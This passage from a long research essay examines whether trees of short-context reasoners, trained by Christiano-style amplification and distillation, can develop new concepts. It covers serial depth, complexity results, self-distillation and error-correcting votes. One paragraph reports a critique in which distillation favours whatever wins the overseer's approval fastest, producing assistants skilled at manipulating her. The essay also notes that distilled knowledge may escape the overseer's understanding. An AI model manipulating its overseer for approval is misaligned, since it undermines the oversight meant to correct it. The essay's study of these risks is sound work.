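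SAIR does provide a simple example of a library that grows during the work. In another version of the second stage, one program handles a batch of puzzles under a shared time limit. A sample program saves results and methods that succeed, then adds them to the prompts for later puzzles. This resembles Ought's relay, except that the program passes on a record of what worked instead of a general account of the project. But the two programs that solved nearly everything didn't use such a record, so these puzzles don't show whether a group can build a field's concepts from the beginning.

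### Who chooses the concepts

People tried to write concepts down for computers long before language models. Expert systems applied rules that their builders had collected from specialists, and Cyc, which began in the 1980s, was meant to do the same for common sense. Yuret (1997), in *The practical problem*, objected that Cyc's designers did the hardest part themselves, which was choosing how to divide the world into concepts. People have to make that choice before they can reason with the concepts, and they can make it in many ways. Where one person sees a table and chairs, a chemist could see a collection of molecules.

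One possible defence of Cyc is that it models an adult, who has finished learning basic concepts and only has to apply them. Yuret replies that this defence works only if people stop needing the abilities they first used to learn concepts. He believes these abilities remain very important for later learning and reasoning.

HCH is less open to this objection than Cyc was, since each node is a person who can form concepts of her own. But she may have only a few minutes to do so, and she already has the library's complete set of concepts, which other people found useful for other problems. If the next advance requires dividing up the subject differently, a good library could even make that advance less likely, because using an existing entry is quicker than questioning it. A group could reduce this risk by having some helpers work without the library and comparing what they find.

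A correct result also needs someone to explain it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

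The article appeared only two weeks after the announcement, so the mathematicians had had little time to study the proof. Still, it shows how much can be missing from a proof that includes every step. To turn such a proof into library entries, someone would have to work out which steps are routine, which contain an idea that could help elsewhere, and how to state that idea without the other 160 pages. Short-context reasoners could compare passages and find recurring arguments. But the idea that matters most for the next problem may appear only once in the proof, and neither counting repetitions nor applying the formula for saving words would identify it.

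## Training a model on what earlier rounds worked out

However good a library is, each new reader has to learn its entries again. Distillation avoids this by training what one round slowly worked out into the weights of the next round's assistants. Suppose the first of Yudkowsky's agents spend their day on algebra and leave behind thousands of solved equations. Instead of reading these, agents in the next round can give an equation to an assistant trained on them and get the solution in a second.

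Patchwork's cache also saved people from repeating work, but only when exactly the same page came up again. A trained model can answer new questions if they are similar enough to the ones it was trained on.

### Six rounds of ten questions

Suppose A(0) answers as H would in fifteen minutes on her own, and H asks the current model ten questions each time she answers a training question. After six rounds, one answer from A(6) stands in for a tree with a million (10⁶) people in its bottom layer.

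With the layers above, that tree would hold 1,111,111 people, who would together need about 278,000 hours for a single answer. If each round of training uses 20,000 questions and H spends fifteen minutes on each question, the six rounds take only 30,000 hours, and A(6) can then answer any number of questions.

If each distillation loses 5% of the team's ability, A(6) retains 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of what the full tree could do. This treats ability as a single number and assumes that the losses simply multiply. The result is far worse if 5% means that one answer in twenty is wrong, and H needs all ten of her answers to be right. Then, even if A(0) never makes a mistake, A(1) is right 95% of the time, A(2) 57% and A(3) 0.3%. To get close to 74%, H must notice most of the wrong answers or manage without them. Asking the same question twice may not help, because two copies of one model tend to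 make the same mistake.

The example also assumes that the team is better than the model in every round, though it needn't be much better. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) points out that ten agents who together do 10% better than one still provide something to learn from. With that 10% gain and a 5% loss, the model would improve by 4.5% a round, but with a loss of more than about 9% it would get worse.

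Finally, H has to think of ten useful questions each time, although she knows no more calculus in the sixth round than she did in the first. She can ask A(5) what to ask, but she has to decide whether to follow its advice.

Some losses are more dangerous than a uniform 5%. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the scheme, describes a case where H runs several copies of the model and stops them as soon as one produces a plan she likes. Distillation then favours whatever wins her approval fastest. After a few more rounds, her assistants could be extremely good at manipulating her, and she would be relying on them to find the problem.

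### AlphaGo Zero and the rules of Go

The standard analogy for the loop is AlphaGo Zero, which trained its network to predict the moves its own search had found. As Christiano explains in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, the network also learned to predict who would win. Both predictions guided the 1,600 search steps before each move, so better predictions led to better moves to learn from.

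According to MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games. Each search was brief, but the network persisted between searches and accumulated an understanding of Go that no single search could have produced. This shows that many short episodes can add up to mastery of a subject that was new to the learner.

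Yudkowsky replied that AlphaGo Zero has a fixed rule for winning. However strange its predictions become, each game ends with a winner, and training on the result corrects them. One reader objected that Christiano's loop is also anchored, because at the bottom of the tree somebody answers without any help. Another replied that a game between two terrible players still has a winner, so the network can learn something neither player knew, but it can't learn this way from a terrible answer to a question. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for testing the loop on tasks without an outside score.

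### Five tasks with a program in place of H

In those tests, Christiano and colleagues trained a model on five kinds of problem without giving it correct answers or a reward. A short program took the role of H. It could split each question, but using it alone to solve a whole problem would have been inefficient.

| Task | What the model had to find | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after up to 63 repeats of the same shuffle | 7,000 |
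| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined in terms of other variables | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label of the group to which a point belongs | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |

Suppose the question is where a card ends up after thirteen repeats of a shuffle. The program asks the model where the card is after six repeats, then where a card in that position would be after another six, and looks up the last move itself. A model that can handle six repeats can thus help produce correct answers for thirteen, and training on those answers lets it handle thirteen in one step. At first the model answered at random, so it could learn only the cases that the program could solve without it. It then learned progressively larger numbers of repeats.

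To save calls to the program, the researchers trained a second model to imitate how the program split questions and combined answers. Patchwork would have needed this kind of prediction to handle pages nobody had seen. The second model then replaced the program in producing most of the training data.

The loop learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers, and used about twice the computation per question. It needed only the thousands of calls in the table, while the model trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples, because splitting a question is easier to learn than answering it. Errors accumulated. On permutation powering, the model was always a little less accurate than the team it imitated, and each team was a little less accurate than the model had been on questions one level easier. But the losses were small enough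 for the model to advance five levels, from two or three repeats to as many as 63.

The shortest-path task shows that the loop can do more than divide a sum into smaller sums. The program used the model to propose the first step of a route, then generated a second proposal, either with the model or at random. If both were possible first steps, it kept the one the model rated as closer. The model learned to find routes by repeatedly improving its own poor guesses.

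These experiments only partly answer Yudkowsky. There was no score, but the program always received correct answers to basic questions, such as where one shuffle sends a card. Its method of splitting each problem was also known to work. So the loop can be stable without a rule for winning if the facts and the method are both sound, but in a new field H would have to find both.

### Byrnes on copying a learner

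In March 2026, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that a model can't learn by imitation how to go on learning. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Deep learning of a subject, by a person or a program, means building concepts on earlier concepts through a very long series of changes to the learner's brain or weights.
2. Once an imitator's training ends, its weights are fixed. Anything it picks up afterwards exists only in its context and in the temporary values it computes from that context.
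3. A model with fixed weights can mimic a few steps of another learning process, but not millions of steps that depend on one another.
4. So an imitator can copy what a learner knew at the stages it observed, but it won't carry on learning as the learner would.

For example, Byrnes expects that a language-model-style network trained on a recording of another program learning the video game Breakout, from its first random moves to expert play, would learn to play Breakout but would not keep discovering better strategies after the recording ends. Similarly, he thinks a model can imitate someone who has studied category theory for a month, but not how that person would develop over years of building a new field. He limits this claim to networks that people can build, and accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could imitate such continued learning, because it could identify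 the learning process itself and run it.

In a thought experiment close to Yudkowsky's, Byrnes often imagines training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books, because almost every sentence would relate one unfamiliar concept to another, and the model would have to make sense of them with the same weights each time it produced a token. A student would be just as lost on her first day, but after three weeks she would understand the same sentences because her brain would have changed. Nobody had run this experiment.

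Several readers objected to the third step. One argued that a model can write while it thinks, so it isn't limited to what it can work out in a single pass. It could write an explanation of matrices that suits it better than any textbook, and reinforcement learning could train it to write such explanations. Byrnes answered that this only adds pages to the textbook, which the model would find as hard to understand as the rest. That seems too strong, since some explanations are much quicker to absorb than others. But the reader granted that current models were bad at writing such explanations, and Cázares's cheat sheets fit Byrnes's prediction, since most of them did harm when they tried to teach a framework.

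Another reader cited research in which a network trained on records of a program's learning seemed to outperform that program. Byrnes suspected that the records continued past the end of the graph, and that the network had therefore seen the program play much better than the graph showed. The reader rechecked and agreed that the graph didn't settle the matter. To test it, Byrnes proposed ending the records while the program is still improving and seeing whether the network surpasses the best play it has seen. In a much smaller experiment, someone trained a network on the first 50 steps of a simple strategy for choosing between slot machines, and the network kept learning correctly up to step 100. Byrnes allows that a network with a large enough internal memory could in principle imitate learning, but doubts that training would ever produce one that does so on a useful scale.

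A different response was to let the model learn something in its context, turn the results into training examples, change the weights, and repeat. Byrnes didn't consider this a counterexample, because the learning would then come from the training. He is right, but his four steps therefore don't rule out Christiano's loop, which changes the weights after every round.

Every copy of A(n) has the same fixed weights until the next training run, which limits what can happen within a round. The tree has to reach each new concept using only notes, pointers and library entries. This can be very inefficient, because the tree only has to succeed often enough to produce training examples. It might get from arithmetic to algebra this way, and the next round would then start with algebra in the model's weights, even if the tree could never have gone from arithmetic to the Hessian in one round. The same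 limit also counts against the shortcut of distilling H's short episodes into a model and then letting it think for years, because the model might have H's knowledge without her ability to learn.

Byrnes also believes that a closed system of language models can't invent useful new concepts and get them into its own weights. If he's right, the loop can't work, but he declined to argue for this view in that discussion. When a reader mentioned a recent success in mathematics, he replied that the system had relied on Lean to check its proofs, whereas human mathematicians made progress for centuries without a proof checker. Like the rules of Go, Lean judges results independently of the model. The success is therefore good evidence for the loop in fields with such a checker, and much weaker evidence elsewhere.

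### Writing experience into the weights

Training a network on something new can make it worse at what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If each round of the loop erased what the model learned in the last, nothing would accumulate. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, a review essay, this problem has become less severe as models have grown. Wider networks forget less, partly because the changes that different tasks require overlap less, and models that have already trained on a lot of text forget less than those trained from scratch. Developers now train language models in several very different stages, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before.

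One way to move knowledge from the context into the weights is context distillation. A model answers questions with a useful text in front of it, and training then teaches it to give similar answers without the text. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, developed a version of this for learning from examples. The same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question x and an expert's response c, while the student sees only x. The student writes an answer, and training makes its choice of each token more like the teacher's. In its basic form, the method minimises

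D_KL(π(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c))

where π(· | x) is the student's distribution over possible answers, π(· | x, c) is the teacher's, and D_KL measures how far apart they are. Distillation normally requires a stronger teacher, as *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) notes. Here the teacher is stronger only because it has seen more.

This is very close to one round of Christiano's loop. If c were what a tree had worked out about the question, the student would learn to reach the tree's conclusion on its own.

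In one test, a model with 7 billion parameters had to choose the right command for a software tool. It succeeded 42% of the time alone and 100% of the time as the teacher, when it had also seen an expert's response to the same question. Seeing that response makes the perfect score less impressive, but the researchers read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found valid reasoning in all of them, so it was not just copying. The teacher's answers also stayed closer to the model's usual behaviour (a distance of 0.68) than those of a model trained in the ordinary way to imitate the expert (1.26). Smaller changes of this kind tend to cause less forgetting.

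Shenfeld and colleagues then trained one model on three skills in turn: chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning. The model learned each skill and kept the earlier ones with self-distillation, but with ordinary imitation its performance on each skill fell as soon as it began the next. They also used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles to teach a model about natural disasters in 2025, which had happened after its original training. In both settings, self-distillation gave better results on the new material and less forgetting.

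The student can also learn from its own mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher receives feedback such as the error message from the student's program. On programming problems, this method gave a better balance between learning and forgetting than a standard form of reinforcement learning. A student trained instead to copy the teacher's answers learned much less and forgot more. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues trained their model on the team's answers. A modern version of the loop would probably do better if the model first attempted each question and the team then corrected its attempt.

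That requires more computation, since the model has to write a fresh answer before each correction. Frequent updates are also expensive and technically awkward, especially if every user needs different ones. Companies are still trying to make them routine. Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, has updated its model as often as every five hours using data from its customers' work. In test-time training, some of the weights change while the model works on a task. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, has a faster approach that uses a second network to read a document and directly produce a small set of changes to the model's weights.

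A harder problem is getting each lesson to help with the next. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts usually picks up another more quickly, and the new one may improve her understanding of the old ones. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes this as the weakest part of learning in current language models. The experiment with three skills doesn't test it, because choosing a software command doesn't require knowing any chemistry. The model also didn't have to discover anything, since people had already written the demonstrations and the articles. A good test of the loop would be six rounds in which each round after the first was impossible without the concepts from the round before.

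### A concept the overseer lacks

Even if such a test succeeded, H would know only what she knew at the start, because the concepts would be in the model's weights, where she can't read them. Before distillation, she could at least follow the pointers from an answer to the work behind it. Christiano and colleagues note that a trained model may solve a problem in a completely different way from the team, perhaps by treating it as a whole. They consider this an advantage, because solving the parts separately is often inefficient. But the tree's records would then no longer explain what the model does. Overseers may be unable to follow work like this even before anyone trains a model on it.

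Christiano proposed a way to keep the acquired knowledge in a form that H can use, which he called learning the prior. Suppose a town has records of repairs to 10,000 bridges and wants to know which others will soon need work (the example is invented). A network trained on the records might predict this well without anyone knowing how. Under Christiano's proposal, the computer instead searches for a text, z, that would help H to make the predictions herself. One candidate might include the claim that steel bolts rust early near the sea. The search tries to maximise

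log P_H(z) + log P_H(D | z)

where D is the set of records. The first term is high if H finds the text plausible before she sees any records. The second is high if, with the text in hand, she would have expected the records to turn out as they did. A claim that bridges with names beginning with M need more repairs might fit some of the records, but H would find it implausible.

Once the search has found a good text, a model learns to imitate the predictions that H makes about new bridges when she uses the text. The scheme is also known as imitative generalization because H decides how the lessons of the old cases apply to new ones, and the model only has to imitate her. If the model predicts that a bridge is about to fail, H can look for the reason in z.

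For a whole new field, though, z would have to be something like a shelf of textbooks, and H has only fifteen minutes. Christiano proposes that H judge and use it with the help of many copies of a model, each of which reads a small part. That works only if short-context reasoners can assess a body of connected concepts that none of them has mastered. Assessing a good textbook may be easier than writing one, but the readers could still run into the problem Byrnes illustrates with linear algebra.

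The text may also leave out something that the network would have learned. An experienced engineer may sense that a bridge is unsafe from a combination of small signs that she has never been able to describe, and a network trained directly on photographs and repair records might learn to recognize the same combination. If no text could teach H to recognize it, the readable version will make worse predictions, and the town will have to choose between more accurate predictions and ones it can explain.

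## Whether a tree of short steps can carry out a long serial computation

Between rounds of training, a tree can use only short episodes. Suppose the next concept would take one person a year to reach, with every ten minutes of thinking building on the previous ten. A working year of 2,000 hours contains 12,000 such steps. A tree can easily run 12,000 episodes, but each one after the first would have to wait for the previous one to finish.

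The total work in a project is the sum of the time everyone spends on it. Its serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. The elapsed time, from the project's start to its finish, can't be less than the serial depth multiplied by the time one step takes. The barrister's emails involve a lot of work but very little serial depth, while in a treasure hunt nearly every step depends on the one before. Most projects are a mixture. If 500 hours of a 2,000-hour project must happen in order, the project will take at least 500 hours however many people help.

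### Halving the number of steps

One simple rule for changing a number is to halve it if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add one. Someone who needs to know what 27 becomes after eight steps can ask one helper what it becomes after four, get 62, then ask another helper what 62 becomes after four more, and get the answer, 142. Each helper can divide her four steps in the same way, until each question involves only one step.

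In general, if F(s, T) is the state that s reaches after T steps, then

F(s, T) = F(F(s, T/2), T/2)

Each layer of helpers doubles the number of steps the tree can carry out, so fourteen layers are enough for 16,384 steps, more than the 12,000 in a working year. For 12,000 steps, the tree has 12,000 nodes that each do one step and 11,999 nodes above them that only divide the question and pass on the result. The upper nodes don't need to understand the state, and could pass on a locked pointer to it.

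The small number of layers matters because Christiano's training loop adds one layer per round. If each node did one step and handed the rest to a single helper, the loop would need about 12,000 rounds. With halving, it needs fourteen, though each round still loses something in distillation.

But halving saves no time, because the second helper can't begin until the first has answered. The 12,000 steps still take 2,000 hours unless each step runs faster. A model that does ten minutes of human thinking in six seconds would finish in 20 hours.

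This also assumes that ten minutes in the tree achieve as much as ten minutes of the single person's year. If each helper spends eight minutes understanding the state and only two on new work, the project needs 60,000 steps. That adds only two layers to the tree, but the project then takes 10,000 hours.

A tree can sometimes shorten the chain. A particular way of shuffling a deck can be written as a list of 52 entries that gives each card's new position. Applying the list to itself gives the list for two shuffles, and applying that list to itself gives the list for four. Six such operations in a row give the list for 64 shuffles. This works because the list has an entry for every position a card could be in. If a state consisted of 100 yes-or-no facts, the list would need an entry for every combination of them, more than 10^30 in all.

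Another shortcut is to guess the halfway state. To check whether one state leads to another, a node could try every possible halfway state, asking one helper whether the first half of the steps leads to it and another whether the second half leads from it to the end state. The second helper doesn't have to wait for the first, so the elapsed time depends on the number of layers, not the number of steps. But if a state consists of 100 yes-or-no facts, each node would again have more than 10^30 guesses to try. The HCH thought experiment allows this because it puts no limit on helpers, but it would be impossible in practice.

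### A state too large for one message

Suppose the state is a row of a million cells, each black or white, and a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Under Rule 110, for example, a cell becomes white if all three are black, all three are white, or only the left one is black. Otherwise it becomes black. No helper can read the whole row in ten minutes. But someone finding the colour of one cell after 20 steps needs only three colours from step 19, and can ask a helper for each.

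Those helpers ask nine questions about step 18, and the number keeps tripling until there are 3²⁰ questions, or about 3.5 billion, about the first row. Nearly all are repeats, because only 41 cells in the first row can affect the answer, then 39 in the next row, and so on down to one, for a total of 441 cells. If the software stores each answer and reuses it, as Patchwork does, people have to work out each cell only once. At a minute per question, that takes just over seven hours of work, compared with more than 6,600 years for 3.5 billion questions. Storing answers doesn't change the serial depth, because every row depends on the row before.

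For 12,000 steps, caching leaves about 144 million cells to work out. Without caching, the number of questions about the first row would have 5,726 digits.

### What the complexity proofs assume

Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes by how the time or memory they require grows with n, the length of the question. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps. PSPACE contains those a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. EXP allows exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps, and R contains every problem that some program is certain to solve eventually.

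In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proved that weak HCH reaches at least PSPACE and strong HCH reaches R. Soon afterwards, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, he raised the lower bound for weak HCH to EXP. Each proof gives H a strategy for simulating a Turing machine that solves the problem.

In the PSPACE proof, the question contains everything on the machine's tape. H simulates one move of the machine, writes out the new tape and asks a helper to continue from there. When the machine stops, its answer passes back up the chain of helpers. This works only if the tape is short enough for H to copy.

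A machine that runs for exponential time may use far too much tape for that. In the EXP proof, H instead asks what state the machine is in after i moves and which symbol it is reading. To answer, a helper asks about the machine's state one move earlier, the symbol it was reading then, and the symbols on either side, much like working backwards through the coloured cells. The questions stay short because i is a number, and even 2¹⁰⁰ has only 31 digits.

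In strong HCH, the message can contain pointers to the parts of the tape on either side of the machine, so the tape can be any length. This lets the tree run any machine that is known to stop.

The proofs assume that H can reliably solve any problem in P and follows her strategy without mistakes. They also assume that training can produce a model of unlimited ability, that H can consult it during training, and that it ends up optimal, meaning that it answers exactly as H would with its help. The proof for strong HCH also assumes that nobody tampers with the pointers. The results are lower bounds, so the schemes might be able to solve harder problems. But H can't generally check the final answers, and she can trust them only because the proofs assume she knows that the model is optimal.

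One commenter objected that real machines presumably can't solve problems outside P in a reasonable time. If so, nobody can build the optimal model, and a safety argument about that model doesn't apply to the one somebody builds. Another replied that no trained model is optimal, but that it is still reassuring if a method works in the ideal case. He objected instead that P is a poor description of what people can do. A person can solve a small example of a very hard kind of problem but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although that is in P.

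This second complaint matters more for short-context reasoners. In the proofs, H gets more time when the question is longer, but a node in Ought's scheme has ten or fifteen minutes whatever the question is. The proofs also put no limit on the number of helpers or the elapsed time. They show that short messages don't by themselves stop a tree from running an enormous program, but they don't show that the program would finish in a practical amount of time.

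### Long computations in little memory

It might seem that a computation a thousand times as long must need something like a thousand times as much memory. For fifty years, the best general result for Turing machines with several tapes saved only a little: a computation of t steps needed memory proportional to t/log t. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, reduced this to roughly

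√(t log t)

For a trillion steps, that is about six million units of memory, ignoring constant factors.

Williams divides the computation into blocks of b steps. Each block's result depends on those of a few earlier blocks, which depend on others in turn, so the computation becomes a tree. The obvious way to work through this tree saves no memory because it keeps a result for every layer. Williams instead uses a method by James Cook and Ian Mertz that reuses the same memory at each layer, and he chooses the block size to minimize the total memory.

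The method saves memory by recomputing the same blocks many times. The time it needs for a single block grows exponentially with b, so nobody would run a research project this way when notes are easy to store. Williams leaves open whether a better trade-off between time and memory exists, and he couldn't extend the result to all computers that can jump to any place in memory, as ordinary ones do. Still, the theorem undermines one argument against short-context reasoners, because it shows that a long computation doesn't necessarily need memory that grows in proportion to its length.

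### Work that extra helpers can't speed up

Adding a million numbers takes 999,999 additions, but a large group can finish in 20 rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) call a problem parallel if it can be split up in roughly this way, meaning that a circuit of simple logic gates can solve it with a number of gates polynomial in the input size n and a depth that grows only as a power of log n. They call every other problem inherently serial.

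The circuit value problem is a standard candidate for an inherently serial problem. The task is to find the output of a circuit of logic gates, given its diagram and inputs. The obvious method is to work through the gates in order, since each needs the outputs of earlier ones. Every problem in P can be translated efficiently into this one, so a fast parallel method for it would give one for all of them. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

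Predicting Rule 110 is as hard as the circuit value problem in this sense. So is predicting some systems of colliding balls, because balls and walls can be arranged to act as a computer. Liu and colleagues suggest that mathematical questions and many planning problems are inherently serial too. If they are right, doubling the number of helpers can't replace doubling the length of the chain, although an exponentially large number of helpers could, as with guessing the halfway state.

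They point out that these claims concern the hardest cases. A problem can be inherently serial in general even though most examples met in practice have a shortcut. A good approximation may also be enough, although Liu and colleagues prove, assuming the usual conjecture, that for certain planning problems even finding approximately optimal actions is inherently serial.

One of their examples is a program that predicts video. If the program keeps track of where every object is, it needs only a small update for each new frame. If it loses track of a ball that has rolled behind a sofa, it may have to work through all the collisions since the ball was last visible. Similarly, a short-context reasoner who receives a good written record of the current state doesn't have to work through the whole history.

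Liu and colleagues also cite experiments with language models. On four sets of mathematics problems, models did better by writing one long chain of reasoning than by writing several shorter ones and taking the most common answer, even when the total number of tokens was the same. On PhD-level science questions, the benefit of this kind of voting levelled off while longer reasoning continued to help. These results show that repeating short attempts is a poor substitute for a long one. They don't show how well a tree would do, because each attempt covered the whole problem, while each step in a tree solves only part of it.

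### Transformers with and without written reasoning

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A transformer that answers without writing out its reasoning can do only a fixed number of operations in a row, however hard the question is. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place such transformers in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve.

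Writing removes this limit, because the model can read each token it has written before producing the next. Li and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that T written steps are enough for a transformer to compute anything a circuit with T gates can. For example, researchers widely believe that tracking five objects through a long series of rearrangements is beyond TC⁰, but a transformer can do it if it writes a number of steps proportional to the number of rearrangements.

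Merrill and Sabharwal, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), found that if the number of written steps grows as log n, a transformer can solve only problems that a program can solve with a very small memory, proportional to log n. If the number can be polynomial in n, a suitable kind of transformer can solve exactly the problems in P. These theorems show that weights capable of this exist, but not that training would find them.

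This is a problem for distillation. Suppose a tree takes 12,000 steps to solve an inherently serial problem, and H trains a model to give the same answers immediately. If the usual conjecture is right, no transformer of reasonable size can do that in general without writing out intermediate steps, however many examples it sees. The model may learn an approximation, or it may write out its steps and take much of the time that distillation was meant to save. Christiano and colleagues tested their loop on repeated shuffles, which are an easier case because they have a shortcut by doubling.

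A model that writes out a long chain also has to fit it into its context. *PENCIL* (2025) describes a way to delete working that is no longer needed. The model writes one marker when it starts a subproblem, another between its working and its answer, and a third when it has finished. A program then removes the markers and the working, leaving only the answer. If a model used this with the halving construction, it would need to keep only the current state and at most one unfinished question for each of the fourteen layers, and the thousands of other steps could be deleted.

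### One mistake in a thousand steps

A helper who gets 99.9% of steps right seems very reliable. But if all 12,000 steps have to be right, and mistakes are independent, the chance of success is

0.999¹²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000006

or about 6 in a million. Checking only the final result would be little help, since the tree would have to repeat the whole project about 160,000 times on average before it succeeded.

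Checking each step is much better. If a checker catches 99 out of 100 mistakes and another helper redoes those steps, the chance that all 12,000 are right rises to about 89%. If the checker sometimes rejects a correct step, this adds work but does no other harm.

Where nobody can recognise a mistake directly, several helpers can do the same step and vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, keep asking new helpers until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each helper is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all the wrong helpers give the same wrong answer, the vote is right with probability

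1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The table shows the chance of completing every step correctly when p is 99.9%.

| Lead required | 12,000 steps | 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote (no checking) | 0.0006% | practically zero |
| 2 votes | 98.8% | 35% |
| 3 votes | 99.999% | 99.9% |

The lead that helpers need in a vote grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so reliability takes little extra work. A lead of two votes requires about twice as much work, but it needn't take much longer because the helpers can work at the same time. They do have to vote after every step or every few steps. If each helper did a thousand steps before voting, only 37% of them would get the whole stretch right, and the work needed to find enough matching answers would rise steeply.

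The assumption that mistakes are independent is harder to satisfy. If most helpers make the same mistake on a particular step, adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Voting among exact copies of one person would be useless unless H varied the wording of the question or asked the copies to use different methods. A language model's answers do vary a little, because it normally chooses tokens partly at random.

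The calculation is also too pessimistic about some kinds of work. A mathematician may notice in June that a lemma from March is false, and repair it without losing everything in between. Long research projects survive many mistakes if somebody eventually notices that the results don't fit together.

### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, leading language models that tried to write out the whole solution succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed almost completely with more.

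In the new system, called MAKER, each model call made a single move. It received a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting position, which the software passed to the next call. Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rates of several models on a sample of steps. They chose GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, because it was much cheaper than the other commercial models at the required reliability. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, it got no step wrong in both.

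The system required a lead of three votes. It also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these were signs of faulty reasoning. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. Discarding them lowered the average error rate only slightly but removed many of the cases in which two replies contained the same mistake. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly. A few steps were unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

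This is strong evidence that short-context reasoners can carry out a very long procedure without letting mistakes build up. But the puzzle lacked most of the difficulties of a research project. The position of 20 disks fits into a short message, so the reasoners didn't need time to get oriented, and all the steps were about equally easy. The puzzle also isn't inherently serial, because a formula gives the position after any number of moves.

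The voting also relied on exact matches, which are easy to find when the answer is a move. Ten good helpers asked for the next step in a proof may give ten different answers, and someone has to decide which are equivalent. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results with a version in which models propose ways to split a problem and other models vote on the proposals. They tried it on multiplying large numbers, where good ways to split the problem are well known.

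### Carrying out a program and finding an idea

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution (following a plan) from insight (coming up with one). They put the strategy in every prompt to test execution alone. In Hubinger's proofs, H's instructions likewise already include a Turing machine that solves the problem. The halving construction needs a rule for getting from one state to the next. In each case, somebody has to know the procedure before the tree can run it.

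H could find almost any idea whose value a computer can test by having the tree generate every possible text in order of length and test each one. Yudkowsky's challenge excludes this kind of success. For Hessian-free optimization, the test might be to run each text as a program and measure how well it trains a network within a time limit. The tree would eventually reach a program that does what Martens's did. But with 30 symbols, there are about 10^738 texts of 500 characters, and the people testing them would learn nothing about curvature from the ones that failed.

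To do better than this, a tree would need people who could tell which few of those texts were worth trying. The proofs give H a strategy for every move of a known machine, but not for choosing which idea to pursue.

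## Choosing the next question

Rafael Harth suspects that deciding what to ask next may be most of the work in solving a hard problem. He compares someone at the top of an HCH tree, who has one hour, with someone who thinks alone for a hundred years. Anyone who expects the second person to solve problems that the first can't has to explain what the second does differently.

The lone thinker also breaks problems up. To multiply 12 by 17 in her head, she asks herself what 10 × 17 is, then 2 × 17, and adds 170 and 34. Both people can also wait for each answer before choosing the next question. Harth finds two remaining differences.

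He calls the first the alternating problem. The lone thinker can go back and forth between asking and answering millions of times, but the node can do so only as often as an hour allows. The second is the translation problem, which arises because people in the tree have to turn everything they tell each other into text. If the people in a helper's branch of the tree work for 1,000 hours, the node gets an answer to read, not 1,000 hours of thought. They may also have found something more important than the answer and left it out because they didn't know it mattered.

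### How much each answer adds

Harth gives each problem a numerical difficulty and counts the problem as solved once someone's progress reaches that number. He then considers how much progress one answer brings.

Harth argues that the share of a problem's difficulty resolved by one answer varies from problem to problem. If it were always a tenth, every problem would take about ten answers, and a node would have time for them all. Harth compares three problems. The first is to write 1/(a + bi) in the form x + yi, and someone who asks how to make the denominator real has nearly finished. The second is to prove that if T is a linear operator on seven-dimensional real space, T² + T + I is never nilpotent (an operator is nilpotent if applying it enough times turns every vector into zero). Someone who asks what "nilpotent" means has taken a small step. The third is a famous open problem, to decide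 whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and asking for the smallest proven gap between primes hardly helps.

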